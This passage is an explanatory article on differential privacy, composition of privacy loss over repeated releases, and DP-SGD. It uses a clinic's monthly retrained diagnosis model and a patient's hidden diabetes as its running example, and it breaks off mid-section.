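# Does differential privacy predict how long a trait stays hidden from a retrained AI model, and does unlearning survive relearning?

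## Hidden traits, retraining and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. A computation meets it if the result is nearly the same whether or not the data include any one person's record. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and Apple, Google and Meta have also adopted it, according to the textbook chapter *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025). The US standards agency NIST gives advice on how to judge claims about it in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

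Machine unlearning methods address a related problem: they try to remove the influence of chosen data, or knowledge of a chosen subject, from a model that has already trained on them.

Suppose a clinic has an AI model that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, test results and medical histories. The clinic retrains the model every month to include new patients. One patient, Ruth, has type 2 diabetes and does not want her employer, who can use the model like anyone else, to find out. Differential privacy's composition theorem bounds how much can leak about Ruth when the clinic uses her record repeatedly. Can she also use the theorem to predict how many months her diagnosis will stay hidden? If the clinic uses unlearning to remove something from the model, does it stay removed once training continues?

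### What is hidden, and from whom

A hidden trait is something a developer tries to keep a model from encoding or revealing. Hidden traits come in three kinds, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

A recorded trait is a fact about a person that appears in that person's own record in the training data. For example, Ruth's diagnosis is a recorded trait if her file in the training set contains the word "diabetes".

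An inferable trait is missing from the data, but patterns in other data reveal it. Suppose Ruth gets the clinic to strike her diabetes diagnosis from her file. Her prescriptions and blood tests are still there, and the model has trained on thousands of other patients in whom the same prescriptions and blood tests went with diabetes. Much less evidence can be enough. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a man who buys bread regularly for years and then nearly stops. An analyst who sees only his shopping might conclude that he has type 2 diabetes, and that conclusion harms him whether or not it is correct.

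Removed knowledge consists of facts or skills on some subject, which need not involve a person, that the developer filters out before training or makes the model unlearn afterwards. For instance, the clinic might not want its model to explain how to turn a common medicine into an illegal drug. That knowledge is scattered across textbooks, papers and web pages, many of which the clinic has good reasons to keep.

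A trait can be hidden from the model, meaning that the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) do not encode it, or hidden only from people who question the model, meaning that its answers do not reveal it. For example, a model may have Ruth's diagnosis in its weights but refuse every question about named patients. The employer then cannot get the diagnosis from the model until someone finds a wording that gets round the refusal. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, tried to strip identifying details from people's private messages before training a chatbot on them, but the chatbot still reproduced conversations from the training data. Fioretto and colleagues point out that a released model can go on carrying information from training data that its developer has since deleted.

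Conversely, even if the weights contain nothing about Ruth, an employer who knows her prescriptions can type them in and get the answer "probably diabetes". The model adds only the link between drug and disease to what the employer already knew about her.

### Training and retraining

Training starts from random weights. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the errors. It repeats this, batch after batch, many thousands of times. Ruth's record shifts a great many weights very slightly, as does everyone else's, so no weight depends on her record alone.

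The clinic can produce next month's model in two ways. It can retrain from scratch, discarding the old weights and training on the whole current dataset, so that Ruth's record affects the new model only if it is still in that dataset. Or it can train last month's model further on the new patients, which takes far less compute. The clinic doesn't use Ruth's record again in this case, but training starts from weights that keep whatever effect her record had on them, and it may gradually remove that effect or leave it more or less intact. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller dataset.

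People can keep old released versions and compare them with new ones. When the released figures are exact, a comparison can reveal one person's data. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires an employee named Rick, and then announces an average of $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary by itself, but anyone who has both can calculate it as 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. If the company had added random noise to both averages, nobody could tell how much of the change came from Rick and how much from the noise. Every useful differentially private computation therefore includes randomness.

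### The definition

Let M be any randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and puts out a result. The result may be a count, a table of statistics or the full set of weights of a trained model. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

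For the clinic, D could be the dataset with Ruth's file and D′ the same dataset without it. S could be the set of all models that answer "diabetes" when someone types in Ruth's name. The inequality limits how much her file can raise the probability that the clinic ends up with such a model. It has to hold for every S, so it covers attacks that no one has thought of yet. The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M, so the inequality holds regardless of what the employer already knows or how much computing power the employer has. Since D and D′ can trade places, it also limits how much her file can lower the probability of such a model.

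The privacy loss for a result is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is with the person's record than without it. ε caps the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for going over the cap. If both are zero, the results for D and D′ have the same distribution. Since a chain of single-record changes connects any two datasets, the result then cannot depend on the data at all. In *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists, Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2017) suggest an ε between about 1/1000 and 1 as a rule of thumb. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.01 lets a probability change by about 1 percent of its value.

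δ has to be tiny, usually far below one divided by the number of people in the data. The reason is a bit alarming. A procedure that picks one of N patients at random and publishes that patient's entire file satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

"Differ in one person's record" can mean that one dataset has an extra record, or that both have the same size and one record has different contents. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition can weaken to as much as 2ε under the second. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses a narrower definition, in which only one attribute of one record differs. Under that definition, the clinic could protect the diagnosis field in Ruth's file at some ε, but her prescriptions are in other fields of the same file, and a guarantee that also covers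 changes to those fields would have a larger ε.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure, so a single result can't show whether it holds. Nissim and colleagues give two examples. A program that prints "John, HIV+" no matter what data it receives leaks nothing about John, because the output doesn't depend on his file. A hospital that publishes its records after removing every HIV-positive patient exposes John to anyone who knows he was treated there and sees that he is missing. The clinic could make the same mistake with a model that refused to discuss its diabetic patients but would discuss all the others.

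### Randomised response

The oldest differentially private procedure, randomised response, predates the definition of differential privacy by four decades. Warner proposed it in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. Suppose the clinic asks its patients whether they have diabetes. Each patient privately flips a coin. If it lands tails, the patient answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the patient flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

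A patient with diabetes says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A patient without it says yes with probability 1/4. A yes is therefore three times as likely from a patient with diabetes as from one without it, and a no is three times as likely from a patient without it. The largest possible ratio is e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

Suppose the employer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Ruth has diabetes, and then sees that she answered yes. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 people would have diabetes, and 75 of them would say yes. Of the 900 without it, 225 would say yes. So 75 of the 300 yeses would come from people with diabetes, and the employer's estimate rises to 25 percent. If she had answered no, it would have fallen to about 3.6 percent. The employer has learned something, but Ruth can still say that the coin determined her answer.

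The clinic still gets a decent estimate for its patients as a whole. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, gives the example of a survey with 400 yeses and 600 noes. About 500 of the 1,000 answers are random and should split evenly, so subtracting 250 from each count leaves 150 yeses out of 500, or 30 percent. The coin flips add a typical error of just under three percentage points, which shrinks as the survey grows.

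### ε as a limit on changing someone's mind

The employer's arithmetic works for any differentially private procedure, and it is simplest in betting odds. A suspicion of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a result equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

Pr[result | Ruth has the trait] / Pr[result | Ruth does not have it]

Desfontaines takes the worst case, an observer who knows every record in the dataset except the target's. Only two datasets are then possible from that observer's point of view, and they are neighbours. So the ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε (with δ = 0), and the observer's odds cannot move by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction. With ε = ln 3, odds of 1 to 9 become at most 3 to 9, the same 25 percent as before. In general a suspicion of p can rise to at most

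e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p)

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | 1% suspicion rises to at most | 10% suspicion rises to at most | 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| ln 3 | 3 | 2.9% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |

At ε = 5 the theorem still holds, but it allows an observer to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty. The label "differentially private" is therefore not very informative without a value of ε. Since ε only sets an upper limit on leakage, a procedure with a large ε may leak much less than the limit allows, and the formula cannot be used to calculate how much less.

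### With the record and without it

The guarantee compares a world in which the clinic used Ruth's record with one in which it left her record out but did everything else the same. It does not compare what people believed before the model existed with what they believe afterwards. People may therefore still learn about Ruth from the model, and for most observers the table does not limit how much they can learn.

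Nissim and colleagues use life insurance to show the difference between the effect of a study's findings and the effect of taking part in the study. Gertrude is 65 and has a $100,000 life insurance policy. Her insurer puts her chance of dying in the next year at 1 percent and charges her $1,000. Then a medical study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2 percent and her premium to $2,000, whether or not she took part in the study. If she did take part, her tests might show a 50 percent chance of a fatal stroke within the year, and an insurer who saw the raw data could raise her premium above $50,000. If the researchers publish only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can rise from 2 percent to at most 2.02 percent, and her premium to at most $2,020.

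So differential privacy limits Ruth's cost of taking part to $20, but it doesn't reduce the first $1,000, which came from other people's data. The calculation starts from the 2 percent probability that the insurer would have assigned without her record. The distinction between what comes from her record and what comes from other people's disappears for the all-knowing observer in the odds calculation, because that observer can learn nothing new about her from a result computed without her record. An ordinary employer doesn't have everyone else's records and can learn a good deal from them through the model.

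Privacy researchers chose this baseline on purpose. Dwork and Roth describe a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They hold that the study did not leak his information, because its conclusion would have been the same without him. A before-and-after comparison would count every discovery that applies to him as a breach. The same objection appears in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022).

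Not everyone accepts the baseline. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's differentially private data as with the older data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and eight colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that to call such predictions a breach is to "define science to be a privacy attack".

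The ten are right about what differential privacy means, but the definition doesn't help a voter who wanted to keep her ethnicity from a campaign, and it doesn't help Ruth for the same reason. If her diagnosis is a recorded trait, the guarantee limits how much her file adds to the employer's suspicion, but it doesn't apply, even at ε = 0.001, if the employer can infer the diagnosis from her prescriptions and a model trained on other diabetics.

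### Groups of records

So far one record has changed at a time. Suppose k records change. Start from D, change one record, then another, and after k steps arrive at D′. Each step can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so the whole walk can multiply it by at most e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε). A procedure with privacy parameter ε for one record has parameter kε for a group of k. (With a non-zero δ the allowance grows as well, to δ times 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), which is more than kδ.)

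The layout of the clinic's database affects how well a patient's privacy is protected. If each visit is a separate row and Ruth came twelve times last year, then ε = 0.1 per row amounts to ε = 1.2 for Ruth. A 10 percent suspicion about her could rise to 27 percent, compared with at most 11 percent if each patient had one row. Desfontaines therefore insists that all of a person's data must count as one record.

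Differential privacy's guarantee also weakens quickly as the group it protects grows. If Ruth's illness were infectious, her relatives' files would hold strong clues to it, so removing her file alone would not protect her. Protection could be extended to everyone she might have infected, but as Bai and colleagues observe, that group may be everyone in the dataset, and protecting everyone at once leaves nothing useful to publish. Removing knowledge from a model raises the same problem on a larger scale. If 10,000 documents teach a dangerous skill, an ε of 0.1 per document becomes 1,000 for the whole set, and the resulting bound, a factor of e^1000, is too large to be a meaningful limit.

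### What happens to the result afterwards

The rule with the most direct bearing on retraining is post-processing: further computation on a private result cannot weaken its guarantee, so long as the computation does not use the protected data again. The proof takes a few lines. Let g be any function that someone applies to the result of M, and let S be a set of possible outputs of g. Write T for the set of all results that g sends into S. Then g(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in T, and so

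Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

If g is random, applying it amounts to picking one of many fixed functions at random and applying that. The inequality holds for each fixed function, so it also holds for their average. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato and Minamide, 2024) contains computer-checked proofs of this rule and of the group rule.

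If the clinic trained its January model with differential privacy and treated the full set of weights as the output, the employer could ask the model a million questions, or obtain the weights and analyze them, without changing the ε for Ruth's file. If the clinic had instead added noise only to the model's answers, the guarantee would cover only those answers, and the weights might encode her whole file.

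Continuing from old weights is also post-processing if the February training uses only new patients and Ruth is not one of them. Her January guarantee then holds for the February model and for every later model that the clinic builds in the same way. A January model trained without differential privacy has no useful ε to preserve, so experiments are needed to find out what later training does to the traces of Ruth's file. Certified unlearning uses the differential privacy inequality to compare the model after unlearning with a never-exposed model, one trained from scratch without the data in question.

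Retraining from scratch can be the worse option for Ruth's privacy, even though it looks cleaner. If her file is still in the dataset in February, the clinic uses the protected data again, so the post-processing rule no longer applies. An employer with both snapshots then has two results that depend on her file, and the February privacy loss adds to the January loss under the composition rule that Steinke and Ullman (2020) defend in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*.

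## How privacy loss adds up over repeated releases

Someone can learn a person's diagnosis by subtracting one total from another. Suppose Ruth starts a new job and joins her employer's health insurance plan. The insurer tells the employer how many employees have claimed for diabetes, believing that a total doesn't identify anyone. The total was 416 the day before Ruth started and 417 the day after. If no one else joined, left or made a first claim, Ruth has diabetes. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* uses these figures to explain the differencing attack, which is also how Rick's salary leaked. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes a variant in which the employer notices that a count rose on the day an employee took off for a medical appointment.

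The insurer can block the attack by adding fresh random noise to each total. It might announce 420 on the first day and 415 on the second. Both are close enough to the truth to be useful, but the noise hides the change of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two noisy totals has a standard deviation of about 14. An employer who tries to tell a rise of 1 from no rise will then be correct about 51 percent of the time.

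If the insurer draws new noise for every answer, the employer can ask the same question many times and average the answers. Errors above and below the truth cancel, so the noise in an average of k answers has a standard deviation of 10/√k. After 10,000 answers it is 0.1, which is small enough to tell 416 from 417.

The insurer could defeat this trick by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it. But the employer can ask a different question each time, such as how many people in a randomly chosen group of employees have diabetes. Each answer gives the employer a noisy equation about the same unknown facts, and with enough equations the employer can solve for them using linear algebra. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* offers the rule of thumb that an attack is probably possible once the number of published values is much larger than the number of people. Researchers have carried out this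 kind of attack on real systems. An insurer that wants to answer more questions therefore has to add more noise to each answer, and it can use composition theorems to calculate how much.

### Basic composition

Let M₁, …, M_k be k procedures that run on the same data with independent noise, where M_j is differentially private with parameter ε_j and δ = 0. Take any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any list of results y₁, …, y_k. Since the noise is independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of the separate probabilities, and so

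Pr[y₁, …, y_k | D] / Pr[y₁, …, y_k | D′] = (Pr[y₁ | D] / Pr[y₁ | D′]) × … × (Pr[y_k | D] / Pr[y_k | D′]) ≤ e^(ε₁) × … × e^(ε_k) = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k)

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms, the privacy losses, add. This is the basic composition theorem. If each of k releases has the same ε, the total is at most kε. If each also has a non-zero δ, the total δ is at most kδ. (The group rule also produces kε, but it concerns k people's records in one release, whereas composition concerns one person's record in k releases.)

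In the coin-flip survey, one yes from Ruth tripled the employer's odds. If the clinic repeats the survey and Ruth flips new coins and says yes again, the two answers together multiply the odds by 9, which raises a suspicion of 10 percent to 50 percent. A third yes would raise it to 75 percent.

No bound can be lower than the sum unless it allows a larger δ. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, note that some procedures reach the full total exactly. Steinke gives an example with k noisy counts, each of which goes up by 1 when Ruth's record is in the data. If the noise in every count is positive, the losses all reach their maximum and have the same sign. The probability of this is only 1 in 2^k, but a guarantee with δ = 0 has to cover every possible result.

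### Why losses partly cancel

Suppose Ruth says yes in the first survey and no in the second. The yes multiplies the employer's odds by 3 and the no divides them by 3, so the employer's estimate returns to 10 percent. If Ruth has diabetes, she gives one yes and one no, in either order, with probability 3/8. Basic composition doesn't account for this cancellation because it adds up the worst case for each release.

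Cancellation matters more when ε is small. In a noisier survey with ε = 0.1, each patient gives the true answer 52.5 percent of the time and the false one 47.5 percent. Ruth, who has diabetes, answers it 100 times. Each yes has a privacy loss of +0.1 and each no a loss of −0.1. On average she says yes 52.5 times and no 47.5 times, for a total loss of 0.5. Chance moves that total up or down by about 1. The basic bound of 10 is correct, but the loss reaches it only if she says yes all 100 times, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^28.

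Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, turned this observation into a general theorem. They wanted a guarantee for someone whose data go into many releases over a lifetime, from different databases and by different methods. Their advanced composition theorem covers k procedures that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private. For any δ′ above zero, the k results together are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

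ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

The term kε(e^ε − 1) limits the average total loss. A single loss can be as large as ε, but its average is much smaller, roughly ε² or less, because probabilities have to sum to 1. If every result were e^ε times as likely with Ruth's record as without it, the probabilities with her record would sum to e^ε, which is impossible. So results that are more likely with her record have to be balanced by results that are less likely with it.

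The square-root term allows for the total loss rising above its average. Each loss lies between −ε and ε, so its standard deviation is at most ε, and the standard deviation of the sum of k independent losses is at most ε√k. It grows with √k rather than k because high and low losses partly cancel, just as 100 coin flips usually come out within about 10 heads of an even split and almost never come out nearly all heads. The probability that the total exceeds its average by more than ε√k times √(2 ln(1/δ′)) is at most δ′. For δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the factor √(2 ln(1/δ′)) is about 5.3.

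With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the formula for 100 releases gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3, compared with 10 from basic composition. Steinke proves a slightly tighter version that replaces the average term with kε²/2, which lowers the bound to about 5.8.

| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Basic bound | Advanced bound | Steinke's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
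| 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 40 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 37.9 | 29.0 |

Below about 35 releases, the basic bound is smaller than the advanced one. The advanced formula includes an allowance of five standard deviations for bad luck, and with only a few releases this exceeds the worst possible loss. For small ε, the two bounds are equal at about 2 ln(1/δ′) releases, or 28 for δ′ = 10⁻⁶. The formula's term for average loss raises this to 35 when ε = 0.1. Both bounds are valid for any number of releases, so a data holder can always use the smaller one.

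The √k growth doesn't last either, because the average term grows in proportion to k. At ε = 0.1, it catches up with the square-root term at about 2,500 releases, and with a large ε per release this happens much sooner. If ε is above ln 2 (about 0.69), e^ε − 1 is greater than 1, so the 2010 formula is worse than simple addition for every k. A clinic that trained each monthly model at ε = 1 would gain nothing from the 2010 formula, though Steinke's version would still help after enough months.

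The δ values of the releases still add up in full. If each of 100 releases has δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is at least 10⁻⁴. For a clinic with 10,000 patients, that equals one divided by the number of patients, which is already too large.

### The tightest bound

Advanced composition gives an upper bound, and the true worst case is lower. Kairouz and colleagues found it exactly by showing that randomised response leaks the most of any procedure with a given ε and δ. For any two neighbouring datasets and any (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure, someone who has only the answer from a suitable form of randomised response can add randomness to it and get results with the same distribution as the procedure's. By the post-processing rule, the procedure can't leak more than the randomised response did. The worst case for 100 releases is therefore 100 randomised-response answers, and the optimal bound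 comes from adding up the probabilities of the different numbers of yeses.

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, that calculation gives a total ε of about 4.8, roughly a quarter less than the advanced bound of 6.3. Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, report savings of 30 to 40 percent in their own comparisons. They also point out that growth in proportion to √k is unavoidable, even for randomised response, so a better proof could reduce only the constants. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes even lower bounds for releases that each meet a second condition, such as a limit on how accurately an observer can tell the two datasets apart.

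When the releases have different values of ε, the exact bound is very hard to compute. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. They also found a fast method that approximates the answer to any desired accuracy, and built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among statistics.

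In Steinke's version of the advanced bound, each release contributes through ε², so one release at ε = 1 counts as much as 100 releases at ε = 0.1. Under basic composition, it counts as much as only ten. If a clinic published monthly at ε = 0.1 for eight years and then made one release at ε = 1, that release could account for about half of its privacy loss under the advanced bound.

### When each release depends on the last

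So far, the k procedures have been fixed in advance. In practice, observers choose their next question after reading the last answer, and a clinic that continues training from last month's weights uses one private result to produce the next. Privacy researchers call this adaptive composition, and both the basic and advanced composition theorems cover it.

Dwork and colleagues describe the setting as a game with k rounds. In each round, an adversary picks two neighbouring datasets, one with Bob's data and one with junk in its place, and any procedure that meets the required ε and δ. The adversary then sees the procedure's result for one of the two datasets. The choice between Bob's data and junk is the same in every round, and the adversary has to work out which it is. The adversary can pick completely different datasets each round and base each choice on everything it has seen, but the k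 results together still satisfy the same bounds as before.

*Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025) shows that the proof of basic composition needs only a small change when the choice of procedure can depend on earlier results. The probability of a whole list of results is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The proof compares this product with and without Ruth's record. At each step, both probabilities assume the same earlier results, and therefore the same procedure, so their ratio is at most e^ε however the procedure was chosen. The advanced theorem takes more work because the losses are no longer independent, but each new loss still has a small average whatever came before it.

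A single private training run already relies on this rule, because each update to the weights depends on earlier updates. If the clinic adds noise at every step, adaptive composition gives the ε for the whole run. The clinic can combine the ε values from its January, February and March runs the same way, even though its dataset changes every month. Some weaker definitions of privacy no longer guarantee privacy when results depend on one another like this.

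An employer might also alternate queries between several private systems. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that the optimal bound still holds if every system has δ = 0. For systems with a non-zero δ, they proved only a weaker bound, in which the total δ may be larger by a factor of up to e raised to the total ε.

### Spending a privacy budget

A data holder can use these theorems to enforce a privacy budget, the largest total ε it will allow, by stopping when the budget is used up. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2025), a set of Harvard University lecture slides, describes a simple version, called a filter, for procedures with δ = 0. Each request comes with its own ε. If the remaining budget covers it, the filter runs the procedure and subtracts that ε. Otherwise it rejects the request. The whole sequence of answers and rejections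 is differentially private at the budgeted ε, even if analysts choose the ε of each request after seeing earlier answers.

Tighter accounting makes it harder to let analysts choose each release's privacy level based on earlier results. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) studies filters that track a whole curve of possible error rates instead of a single ε. It gives counterexamples in which such a filter allows more leakage than the budget permits because analysts chose privacy levels this way.

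Suppose the clinic sets a budget of 10 and uses ε = 0.1 on each release. Basic composition allows 100 releases, advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ allows about 216, and Steinke's version allows about 270. At one release a month, the budget would last about 8, 18 or 22 years, though when it runs out may have nothing to do with when a trait comes out. In the first 100 months, the clinic would publish the same results and leak the same amount under all three methods, which differ only in how tightly they bound the leakage.

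The ranking reverses with a smaller budget of 1, where basic composition allows 10 releases and advanced composition allows only 3. A budget of 10 is very generous, because it lets an observer's odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, enough to turn a 10 percent suspicion into 99.96 percent.

The clinic can also fix the number of releases first and then choose the noise. If it wants to publish 100 counts with a total ε of 1, basic composition allows ε = 0.01 for each. The usual method for δ = 0 then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to every count, so a true count of 416 could easily come out as 300 or 550. With normally distributed noise, Steinke's accounting and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, a standard deviation of about 54 is enough for the same total ε. For 10,000 counts, the standard deviations are about 14,100 and 540. The √k rule matters in practice because a training run has thousands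 of steps, and under basic composition the noise would drown out the data.

### A count that really does wear down

Composition describes how fast repeated releases could reveal a secret, and in one simple case it also describes how fast they do. The employer knows that exactly 416 of Ruth's colleagues have claimed for diabetes and wants to know whether Ruth has too, which would make the count 417. The insurer releases the count k times, each time adding fresh normal (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of 10. The employer, who at first considers 416 and 417 equally likely, averages the k answers and guesses 417 if the average is above 416.5.

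The two possible truths are 1 apart, so the cut-off is 0.5 away from each. The average has a standard deviation of 10/√k. The guess is right whenever the error in the average doesn't cross the cut-off, which has probability

Φ(0.5 / (10/√k)) = Φ(√k/20)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, comes out below x.

| Releases | Standard deviation of the average | Employer guesses correctly |
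|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 1 | 69% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 98% |

No other way of using the answers would do better. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define a measure of privacy, μ, that fits this situation. A procedure has parameter μ if telling whether a person's record is in the data is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has its centre at 0 or at μ. For a noisy count, μ is the most that one person can change the count divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so here it is 1/10. The composition rule, as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) states it, is

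μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²)

For k equal releases, the total μ is √k/10. The best possible guess between two such normal distributions is right with probability Φ(μ/2), which is again Φ(√k/20), so the theorem's limit equals the employer's actual success rate.

Even here, ε alone would be misleading. After 100 releases the tightest ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 4.9, which allows the employer's odds to grow more than 130-fold, but the employer is right only 69 percent of the time. If Ruth does have diabetes, the privacy loss after 100 releases follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so a typical result multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The ε of 4.9 describes unlucky results that hardly ever occur. By 1,600 releases the mean loss has grown to 8 and the standard deviation only to 4, so even a typical result reveals her diabetes.

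The match depends on Ruth's condition staying the same, the insurer using her record every time, every answer being about the same count, and the noise being new each time. If the insurer stored its first noisy answer and sent it out 1,600 times, the employer would still be right only 52 percent of the time. Counting a separate privacy loss for each copy would give a large total, even though only the first answer caused any loss.

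Dong and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem for privacy. Under suitable conditions, the combined guarantee of many small private releases approaches the Gaussian guarantee, whatever kind of noise each release used. In one of their examples, the approximation is very close after 10 releases. So the √k pattern is common among guarantees. The pattern describes actual leakage only if the releases carry repeated, independent evidence about the same fact and the observer knows how to combine it.

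### Separate groups of people

Losses add because the same person's record goes into each release. If each release uses a separate group of people, the losses don't add. This rule is called parallel composition. Suppose the clinic publishes a noisy count of diabetic patients for each of 12 age groups, with ε = 0.1 for each count. Ruth is in only one age group, so adding or removing her record changes the probabilities for only that group's count. In the product of likelihood ratios, 11 factors equal 1 and the other is at most e^0.1, so the whole table has ε = 0.1 for Ruth instead of 1.2.

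The Harvard slides show that the privacy loss depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If two datasets count as neighbours when the contents of one record differ, changing Ruth's age could move her from one group to another. Two counts would then change, so the table's ε would be 0.2. The clinic would have to double the noise to get back to 0.1.

The rule holds only when the groups contain different people. Asking about different things isn't enough. A count of patients with diabetes and a count of patients with high blood pressure both use Ruth's file, so their privacy losses add.

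When a clinic retrains every month, the data it uses can affect a patient's privacy bound more than the theorem used to calculate it. If the clinic trains privately on its full patient list each month at ε = 0.1, Ruth's total bound after 100 months is 10 by addition or 6.3 by advanced composition. If it trains only on each month's new patients, her total stays at 0.1. But if she returns for treatment and the clinic trains on her file again, the monthly groups overlap and that month's loss adds to the first.

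## Can a privacy budget be turned into a hiding time?

Suppose the employer puts the chance that Ruth has diabetes at 10 percent. Her diagnosis counts as hidden as long as the clinic's models can't raise that estimate above 50 percent. A rise from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 9, so Ruth's privacy budget is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the clinic retrains every month at ε = 0.5, four runs use 2.0 of the budget and a fifth would exceed it, so the diagnosis should stay hidden for four months and come out in the fifth.

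The same division, budget over ε per run, would give a date for any trait and any schedule. It rests on five premises:

1. Each training run has a known, finite privacy loss.
2. Each run uses the same record.
3. The record is the only route to the trait.
4. Observers see every version of the model.
5. Actual leakage follows the bound.

The insurer's noisy count of diabetes claims came close to meeting all five premises, and the theorem predicted how fast the employer would find out. The premises are harder to meet with AI models. The third fails for any trait that can be inferred, because the employer can work out Ruth's diabetes from her prescriptions and a model trained on other people's data. Whether the other four hold depends on how the clinic trains its model, whose records it uses and who is watching.

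### Training with a known privacy loss

Ordinary training has no finite ε that anyone can calculate. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, but the amount of randomness isn't set according to how far one record can move the weights, which can be a long way if the record is odd. For an observer who knows the random seed, the number that fixes all those random choices, training is deterministic. Training with Ruth's record gives one set of weights with probability 1, and training without it gives a different set. For the first set, the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy unless δ = 1.

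An infinite ε per run would make the hiding time zero. That prediction is wrong, since an ordinary model may never reveal Ruth's diagnosis. An infinite bound only means the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

To get a finite ε, developers use differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the error on that example changes as each weight changes. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch and moves the weights a small step against the average. DP-SGD makes two changes. If an example's gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the computer shrinks it to length C, which is called clipping. It then adds normally distributed noise to the average. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, write each update in this form:

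θ_new = θ_old − η × (average clipped gradient + noise)

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. In a batch of n examples, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of σC/n, where the developer chooses σ.

Suppose the clipping limit for every record is C = 1, and Ruth's unusual test results give her record a gradient of length 20. Clipping shrinks that gradient to length 1. Adding or removing her record then changes the sum of the batch's gradients by at most C, and the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σC. The ratio of the maximum change to the standard deviation is 1/σ, which plays the same role here as μ did for the noisy count. Adaptive composition then gives the ε for a run of thousands of updates.

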